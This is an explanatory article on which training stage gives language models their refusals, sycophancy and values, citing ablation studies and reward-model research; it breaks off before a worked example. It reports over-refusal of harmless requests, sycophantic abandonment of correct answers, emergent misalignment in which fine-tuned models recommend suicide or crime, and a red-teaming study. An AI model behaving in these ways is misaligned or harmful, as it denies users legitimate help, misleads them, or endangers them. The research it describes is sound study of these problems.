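# Whether the constraints on a language model's behaviour are learned in pre-training or in preference-based fine-tuning

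## How a language model is trained, and what it means for a constraint to come from one stage

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The assistants that companies build from these models decline some requests, give fairly stable answers when users ask for their opinions, and sometimes stand by a correct answer when the user objects. Developers train these systems in stages, with different data and objectives at each stage, and researchers disagree about which stage produces which behaviour. A developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless questions, or to give way less easily under pressure, needs to know which data to change.

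### The stages in order

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The model processes a very large body of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to give the actual next token a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, published with all their training data and with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Olmo 3's pre-training used 5.9 trillion tokens. The next-token objective does not mark any continuation as more helpful or less harmful than another, so a model that has only been pre-trained treats an instruction as text to complete. Barolo (2026) shows this in *From Tokens to Agents* by giving the same prompt to two versions of one small model.

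Mid-training follows, on a smaller and more selective mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase whose data are more specialised than general web text but still mixed with it. In Olmo 3 this phase used 100 billion tokens. About 1.1 percent of them were example conversations from *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe for turning models into assistants, and another 5 percent were instruction-style tasks. The Olmo team kept the conversations but removed the special markers between speakers' turns, because models trained on the markers at this stage began to emit them and their score on a school mathematics test fell from 49 to 0. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that instruction data greatly reduces the fine-tuning a model needs later, even at around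 1 percent of the samples.

The result is the base model. Despite the name, recent base models have often been trained on more than ordinary text. If an Olmo 3 base model declines a request, it may have learned to do so from the web or from the assistant conversations in mid-training.

Everything after this point is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations with good answers. For the instruct version of Olmo 3, the examples covered 2.15 million prompts, about 110,000 of them from three safety datasets. A preference stage comes next, and many recent pipelines then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer.

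Post-training takes much less computation than pre-training. According to Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*, pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation). To turn it into the assistant InstructGPT, OpenAI used 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. The gap has probably narrowed since then. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model spent roughly 47 days in pre-training and mid-training and 9 in post-training. Neither ratio measures how much each stage influences behaviour, since a short stage can change a great deal.

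### The preference stage in formulas

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Learning from human feedback began with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers then applied it to models that summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to a broad range of written instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers broke every ranking into pairs. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. From the pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, its loss, the quantity that training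 makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of pairs. The score $r_\phi$ comes from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the labeler prefers $y_w$.

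Suppose a prompt asks for help forging a prescription, and the labeler prefers a refusal to a set of instructions. If the reward model scores the refusal 2 and the instructions 1, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the refusal is $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give a loss of 0.31, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. The reward model therefore learns which of two responses is better, but not a fixed score below which a response is unacceptable.

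Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model itself to produce responses with high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training, normally after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Developers usually maximise the objective with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation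 (PPO).

Suppose the starting model refuses the forgery request 20 percent of the time and complies 80 percent, with scores 2 and 1 as before and $\beta=0.5$. A model that does not change has an expected reward of 1.2 and no penalty, so its total is 1.20. A model that always refuses has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 0.80 for differing from the starting model, so its total is also 1.20. A model that refuses about 65 percent of the time has the highest total, 1.41. A smaller $\beta$ would raise that refusal rate.

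Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho_w-\log\rho_l)\big)\Big]$$

The new symbol $\rho_w$ is the preferred response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the frozen copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Each ratio shows how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, and its scaled logarithm serves as the reward score. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the gap between the scores is 0 and the loss is 0.69. When the probability of the refusal has risen from 20 to 65 percent and that of compliance has fallen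 from 80 to 35 percent, the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31, as in the reward-model example. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so the model learns differences between the two, including differences that nobody meant to reward.

*Tulu 3* describes RLVR as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a verification function, which rewards a response if it gets a sum right or follows the instruction. The training stages have since become less distinct. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its models, describes a single RLVR stage after SFT that covers safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning.

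### What counts as a constraint

A constraint here means a learned regularity that limits what a model says or does. A lack of ability does not count, so a model is constrained from writing working malware only if it could write it and reliably declines.

Refusal of harmful requests is the most familiar case. A second is whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user replies "that's wrong". Giving up the answer is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being accurate. A third is the model's stated values, meaning the positions it takes, or declines to take, when a user asks about abortion or animal testing. The last is how the model acts as an "AI assistant" when the stakes are high, for example when the prompt puts it in charge of a company's e-mail and it finds a plan to replace the model. Ordinary text contains many stories about AI systems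 in such positions, so pre-training is at least a plausible source of this behaviour.

We have no reason to expect all four to come from the same stage. Developers write training data specifically to teach refusal, but models also give in when users push back, even though few developers write data to teach that.

### Stage and signal

The question "Where did the model learn this?" can be about the stage at which the behaviour appeared or about the signal the model learned it from, which may be human judgements, another model's judgements, a rule, or plain text. Stage and signal were more closely linked in 2022 than they are now. The table compares InstructGPT with the instruct version of Olmo 3.

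| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | GPT-3, on broad internet text | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other text |
| Mid-training | None reported | 100 billion tokens, part of them instructions and model-written reasoning |
| SFT | About 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by contractors | 2.15 million prompts, with many answers written by models |
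| Preference stage | 33,000 prompts, with answers ranked by contractors; reward model, then PPO | 260,000 pairs, ranked by GPT-4.1 or by a rule; DPO |
| RLVR | None | Mathematics, code and general chat |

For about half of the pairs in the preference row, Ettinger and colleagues took one response from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the same family. They always marked the large model's response as better, without comparing the two texts. For most of the other half, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. So a behaviour that Olmo 3 acquired in this stage came from preference data, but human preferences influenced it at most indirectly.

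Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* why it matters what we mean by a constraint coming from one stage. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer, objected to its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12 percent after SFT and 32 percent after DPO, but the researchers found no conversation in the preference data that rewards caving in. They then trained only on the pairs in which a large Qwen model's response was preferred to a small one's, and the rate was 35 percent. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, it fell to 0.6 percent, although the stage, prompts and responses were the same. The large Qwen model caves in 22.5 times as often as the small one, and DPO passed this difference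 on to Olmo.

One stage can also include training usually associated with another. The Olmo team replaced older answers in its SFT data with new ones from GPT-4.1, a finished assistant, so any preferences OpenAI trained into GPT-4.1 can reach Olmo 3 before its preference stage begins. Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pre-training text into the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tests.

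### Three positions

One view is that post-training installs constraints. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely", as Ouyang and colleagues put it, and web text contains forgers' advice as well as refusals to give it. On this view, a model does not favour the refusal until later training marks it as better. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this, since labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. But the same paper also reports that labelers preferred the large InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few well-chosen examples in its prompt. This suggests that some of the wanted behaviour was present before post-training.

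Others hold that post-training selects or strengthens what pre-training supplied. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source": it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. The book's example is a model whose search queries were all malformed, so that every attempt failed and the reward stayed flat until a short round of SFT on a few hundred good examples. The mathematics has the same shape. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best solution to the RLHF objective is the starting model's own probabilities, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

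$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability. The superficial alignment hypothesis, on which a little fine-tuning is enough because the abilities are already in place, belongs to the same family of ideas. The formula supports less than it seems to, however. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, a refusal that the starting model would give once in a thousand times becomes one that it gives 96 times in a hundred. Whether to call that selection or installation is partly a matter of words. SFT, moreover, is not bound by the formula, since it can train a model on text that the model would practically never have produced, and in the search example SFT was what supplied the material.

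The remaining position is that the stages interact, so neither has a fixed share. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on two early base models with different mid-training mixes. The model whose mix had too little reasoning text never learned to reason at greater length, while the other did. That result concerns an ability, and a constraint may not behave the same way. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies the idea to safety by adding structured safety examples, generated by the base model itself, to mid-training, before the usual SFT or reinforcement learning. If the effect of later safety training depends on such preparation, a statement like "70 percent of refusal comes from post-training" holds for at most one training recipe.

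### What a removal experiment compares

Much of the evidence on these positions comes from ablations, in which researchers train one model with the full recipe and a second from the same starting point with one component left out, such as the safety prompts in SFT. Suppose they give both models the same 100 harmful requests, and the full model refuses 90 while the reduced model refuses 60. The safety prompts account for the difference of 30, given that the rest of the recipe was in place. The other 60 refusals come from something else, but the comparison doesn't show what.

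What researchers learn from leaving out part of training depends on which part they leave out. Dropping the whole preference stage removes both the optimisation method and the judgements. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) separated the two by keeping the reward model and dropping the reinforcement learning. They drew 16 responses from the SFT model and used the reward model to select the best, without further changing the language model's weights. The label swap by Blank and colleagues does the reverse, keeping the method and changing only the signal.

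## Removing the safety reward or the safety data from post-training

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early comparison of this kind. They tested four versions of a chat model, two that used the same preference signal and two that did not use it. They paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make the model say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which version they were attacking.

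The plain version was a pre-trained model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply as an assistant. The prompted version had 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the rejection-sampling version, the researchers drew 16 responses from the prompted model each time and kept the two that a reward model rated least harmful. For the RLHF version, they trained the prompted model with reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Each version came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.

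The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. Rejection sampling gave the best protection at every size, although the researchers thought its responses were often harmless only because they were evasive. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters their harmlessness scores equalled those of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling doesn't change the language model's weights, so the prompted model wrote every response it returned. The prompted model was therefore easy to provoke but also produced safer replies to the same attacks, and the reward model only had to select them. This favours the view that preference training selects from behaviours the model can already produce.

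The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harmlessness scores come from the reward model whose scores RLHF maximises. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Reviewers who read a sample of the conversations agreed poorly on which attacks had worked, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement).

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the same pre-trained model with different safety rewards or with none, so any difference between the results has to come from post-training. OpenAI has since replaced the method, and the study is now mainly of interest for its comparisons.

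The researchers wanted an alternative to human safety ratings, which can make a model overcautious or teach it odd habits. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. So the researchers wrote down which requests the model should refuse, in four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), and what a good refusal looks like. They then broke this policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" or "contains disallowed content". A second language model, the grader, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. These probabilities enter the reward:

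$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the response. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each $\phi_i$ is a feature, usually the probability that one of the statements is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

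Suppose again that a user asks for help forging a prescription. The helpfulness model scores the instructions 1.5 and any refusal 1.0, so the instructions would score highest on helpfulness alone. Let the weights be −2 for disallowed content, +0.5 for a short apology and −1 for criticising the user. If the grader assigns a 95 percent probability that the instructions are disallowed, their total is 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4. If it assigns a 90 percent probability that a refusal contains a short apology, the refusal's total is 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45. If it also assigns a 90 percent probability that the refusal criticises the user, the total falls to 1.0 + 0.45 − 0.9 = 0.55.

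In the main experiments, the researchers fitted the weights to data instead of setting them by hand. They generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, and fitted the weights so that a better response would score at least 1 point higher than a worse one. This was necessary because the helpfulness model alone gave similar scores to good refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content.

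The main comparison has three models, all trained with PPO.

| | Helpful-PPO | Human-PPO | RBR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in SFT | None | Chosen or written by annotators | Synthetic |
| Reward | Helpfulness only | Reward model trained on helpfulness and human safety ratings | Helpfulness plus rules |
| Safety prompts in reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safe responses to 790 unsafe prompts (automatic rating) | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
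| Harmless prompts not refused, out of 283 (human rating) | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |

Helpful-PPO was trained without the safety examples, the safety prompts or the safety reward, so the difference between it and the other two models measures the combined effect of all three. That effect is large on unsafe prompts. But more than two thirds of Helpful-PPO's responses were still safe, and the comparison doesn't show why. "Safe" here means free of disallowed content, which a model can achieve without refusing.

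An OpenAI classifier had flagged the 790 unsafe prompts in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The automatic ratings in the table use the same kind of yes-or-no statements as the training reward, which may inflate RBR-PPO's score. Mu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with two other classifiers. OpenAI's moderation model rated 73.7 percent of Helpful-PPO's responses safe and 95.9 percent of RBR-PPO's. Meta's Llama Guard 2 gave 85.7 and 95.2 percent. All the classifiers ranked Helpful-PPO last, but its gap to RBR-PPO shrinks from 27 points in the table to less than 10 with Llama Guard 2.

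The last row of the table covers over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. Human-PPO, for instance, refused to discuss the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The 283 prompts mix real WildChat requests with questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On XSTest alone, Human-PPO answered 95.5 percent, so most of its over-refusals were probably on the WildChat requests, which the classifier had flagged but human evaluators considered acceptable.

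The human evaluators also rated 93.6 percent of Helpful-PPO's responses safe, compared with 69.3 percent on WildChat. The figure is probably higher because it covers all 353 prompts in the human evaluation, only 70 of which called for a refusal. If nearly all the unsafe responses were to those 70, Helpful-PPO failed on about a third of them, as it did on WildChat.

### Taking the recipe apart

Mu and colleagues also left out parts of the RBR recipe one at a time. For this they used a smaller model and a different set of test prompts, so the percentages below are not comparable with those above. The last column covers only prompts that call for a brief refusal. It gives the share of all responses to them that were in the ideal style, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with no lecture. (The appendix table with these results appears to have the headings for safety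 and over-refusal swapped. The assignment here follows the paper's own description of the results.)

| | Safety SFT | Rule reward | Helpfulness score on safety prompts | Safe | Harmless prompts not refused | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-PPO | No | No | No safety prompts used | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Without the rule reward | Yes | No | Yes | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
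| Without safety SFT | No | Yes | Yes | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Without the helpfulness score | Yes | Yes | No | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Full RBR-PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

How much safety SFT contributes depends on what else is in the recipe. Compared with Helpful-PPO, the version with safety SFT but no rule reward is 4.3 points safer, though part of that gain may come from the safety prompts it also had in reinforcement learning. The version with the rule reward but no safety SFT is 10.9 points safer. If the two effects added up, the full recipe would have reached 100 percent, but it reached 94.5. The version without safety SFT reached 95.8, which is within the margin of error, so removing only safety SFT from the full recipe would have suggested that it does nothing for safety.

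Safety SFT did reduce over-refusal. The model answered 93.7 percent of harmless prompts with it and 88.8 percent without it. The synthetic examples included harmless requests with helpful answers, and perhaps a model that starts reinforcement learning with a rough idea of the boundary is less likely to refuse too much while learning it. Removing the helpfulness score from the safety prompts made little difference to either measure.

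A later training stage can erase what an earlier one taught, as happened with refusal style. After safety SFT, and before any reinforcement learning, 56.2 percent of responses to prompts that call for a brief refusal were in the ideal style. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone then reduced this to zero, while safety barely changed, from 89.7 to 89.2 percent. Someone who tested only the finished model would see no sign that SFT had taught the style.

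Post-training can evidently still make a model safer after everything labelled "safety" has been removed from it. Before reinforcement learning, 71.1 percent of Helpful-PPO's responses were safe, and afterwards 84.9 percent were, although its training data contained no requests for unsafe content. Mu and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data reward politeness, which may go along with safety, but they did not test this. The reward model may also have kept tendencies from its own pre-training, a possibility discussed in a later section. The training did not reward refusal as such, since the helpfulness reward model did not score refusals above disallowed content. Yet in one example, when a user asks how to make a bomb, the large version of Helpful-PPO declines and talks about people's safety.

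### How a safety dataset can teach a model to refuse everything

The Human-PPO in these comparisons was the researchers' second attempt. The first had a perfect safety score, but it also refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the preference data. For harmful prompts, annotators had ranked good refusals at the top. For harmless prompts, a refusal should come last, but only a third of these prompts had a refusal among the responses to rank. Overall, the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The reward model learned that refusing harmful requests is good, but it had too few examples to learn that refusing harmless ones is bad, so it scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. Under such a reward, a model that always refuses does well on harmful prompts and loses very little on harmless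 ones.

The researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next model no longer refused everything. The base model was the same, so the over-refusal came from the preference data. The safety comparisons made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's training data.

Even the corrected Human-PPO refused more often than the researchers wanted. In the smaller model, adding the rules to the human-trained reward model raised the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 75.3 to 91.7 percent, but lowered safety from 99.3 to 96.2 percent. Using a higher proportion of prompts that call for refusal in reinforcement learning made the model safer but more prone to over-refusal.

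*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found a similar dependence in supervised fine-tuning.

The 2026 paper compares two sets of harmless examples, each used in training alongside harmful prompts paired with refusals. One has about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The other has only 248, built around "refusal triggers", the cues in harmful prompts that a model comes to associate with refusing. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can be triggers, though they are ordinary in database programming. The models trained with Alpaca refused many harmless requests, while the 248 examples gave a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Harmless data evidently correct over-refusal only if they resemble requests the model is likely to mistake for harmful ones.

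### Replacing refusals with partial answers

In 2025 OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the model gives as much help as the safety policy allows. The reward is a product,

$$r = h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A thorough answer that seriously violates the policy gets $1\times 0=0$. A bare refusal might get $0.2\times 1=0.2$, and a general answer without the dangerous details $0.7\times 1=0.7$. In a sum like that of Mu and colleagues, enough helpfulness can in principle make up for a violation. In a product it can't, if the safety score is zero.

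The researchers tested the method on two models with the same architecture, pre-training data, amount of safety training and other post-training. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned to give safe partial answers. Human reviewers rated 87 percent of the first model's responses safe and 90 percent of the second's. The reviewers found the second model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the first in 30 percent, and the rest were ties. Post-training thus largely determines what form the constraint takes. However, both models had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how either would behave without it.

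### Varying the amount of safety data

Developers of open models have published simpler experiments that vary only the amount of safety data. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta fine-tuned six copies of a pre-trained model on 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of about 100,000 safety examples, along with the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples each time. With more safety data, the average safety score rose markedly and the very unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. The paper presents this as an experiment on the RLHF stage but cites the SFT training procedure, so the results tell us more about the effect of the data than about either method.

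Meta scored the responses with its own reward models, which raises the same worry about circularity as in the Anthropic study. The developers also counted refusals directly and found that over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data, a side effect that the helpfulness score did not show. Even with all the safety data, the rate was only about 0.05 percent on ordinary prompts, but it was much higher on 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

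In an example from the same report, an earlier model writes a scam e-mail requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, and a later model refuses. The earlier model is the second SFT version and the later one is the fifth RLHF version, so the safety reward is only one of several differences between them. Meta also compared two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in RLHF and one without, which is closer to a removal experiment. The checkpoint trained with those prompts also had higher safety scores, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

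How much safety data is needed also depends on the base model. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. The smaller model was also harder to make safe without causing over-refusal.

*Tulu 3* compares Llama 3.1 8B trained on the full SFT mix with the same model trained on the mix without its safety datasets. Removing those datasets lowered the average score on the safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other skills hardly changed; the score on a school mathematics test, for example, went from 76.2 to 76.9. The paper calls safety "orthogonal" to the rest of the mix, meaning that adding or removing the safety data has little effect on anything else.

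The remaining 74.7 is harder to explain. The developers also tested other SFT models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 at the same size, and two of them scored only 43.5 and 47.8, so the base model does not guarantee a high score. Either the model learned some safety from the rest of the Tulu data, or training on the other mixes suppressed safe behaviour that the base model already had. The first explanation is plausible because finished assistants such as GPT-4o, which had safety training of their own, wrote many of the answers in the Tulu mix. The real conversations from WildChat are not an obvious source, though, since removing them raised the safety score slightly, to 95.2. The developers would have needed to test the base model too to determine which explanation is right.

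### Helpful-only models

Large developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety training, mainly to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several such versions from different points in training, and on versions with broad safety training.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported how two versions of Claude Opus 5 did on a test of running an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, and the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run a campaign on its own. This is good evidence that post-training accounts for the refusals, but the refusals constrain the model only in the parts of a campaign that it could carry out.

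*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI first filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions.

This second step makes the helpful-only model something other than GPT-4o minus its safety training. Suppose the full model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, a version with no safety training refuses 40, and a version trained to answer everything refuses 2. Safety training then accounts for 55 refusals. Someone who compared the full model with the helpful-only one would get 93, because training against refusal has also removed 38 of the 40 that were there without any safety training. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has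 not published the middle one for GPT-4o.)

The training also affected the model's responses to requests it was not meant for. Wang and colleagues put 44 questions to the model, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted responses that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The helpful-only GPT-4o gave such responses 7 percent of the time. In about half of these cases, a user had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and gave detailed instructions. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers think the helpful-only training itself caused this. Rewarding a model for supplying instructions for self-harm could make it volunteer such advice, but it is not obvious that leaving out safety data would.

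OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, was trained without safety data. It still refuses requests in some domains, though users can often persuade it to comply more easily than the standard version. The Helpful-PPO model of Mu and colleagues was also trained without unsafe requests, and it declined to explain how to make a bomb. Both are closer to a true removal of safety training than the helpful-only GPT-4o. Their refusals could come from the base model or from ordinary helpfulness data, and neither experiment can distinguish these sources.

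Wang and colleagues also tested whether safety training protects a model against later harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, each set in a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. This can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Both versions became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training gave GPT-4o little protection against this fine-tuning.

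The result was different with reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded both versions of o3-mini for incorrect answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses, whereas in SFT both versions copy the same bad answers, whatever they would have said on their own. This explanation fits the RLHF objective, which reweights responses the starting model already gives. But the two experiments also used different models, and OpenAI made their helpful-only versions in different ways, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

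## Where a reward model gets its preferences

In the removal experiments above, the reward model counts as part of post-training, but a reward model starts out as a language model. Developers take a pre-trained model, usually one with some fine-tuning as an assistant, and replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on preference data, which may not change everything the other layers learned earlier. Removing a reward model can therefore also remove something that pre-training supplied.

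### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any response, so researchers can test every possible one-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "freedom". The choice of base model accounted for about 27 percent of the variance in how much the ten models' token rankings differed.

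Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and sorted the answers using two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list separates agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). The other covers five moral foundations. For each reward model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

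| Value | Which reward models rank it higher as "the best thing" | Result for "the worst thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Reversed |
| Communion | Gemma | Reversed |
| Care | Gemma | Reversed |
| Authority | Llama | Same direction |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Same direction |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Same direction |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

If a reward model really favours care, it should rank care words high as answers to a question about the best thing and low as answers to a question about the worst. Agency, communion and care pass this test, but authority, loyalty and sanctity do not. The differences between model families on those last three may only show that one family scores such words higher whatever the question.

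The differences in agency and communion are of medium size, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time. Both families have more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, a Gemma-based model has five communion words and no agency words in its top ten, while a Llama-based model has 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

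These ten models alone can't show that the base model is the cause. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, and the developers used different data and methods.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference from the language models they were built on, those language models should show it too. Christian and colleagues looked up the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions matched the reward models. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The base models showed the same pattern before any instruction tuning, so the difference originates before post-training. We can't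 tell from this whether it comes from ordinary web text or from the more selected data of mid-training.

The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. An earlier formula gave the best solution to the RLHF objective for a given reward. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_2$ the result. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect their order. DPO relies on this relation, but the formula also works for two models with no common history, as long as neither gives an answer zero probability. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, $r$ is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained Llama that way.

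Here is an example with invented probabilities, $\beta=1$ and $c(x)=0$.

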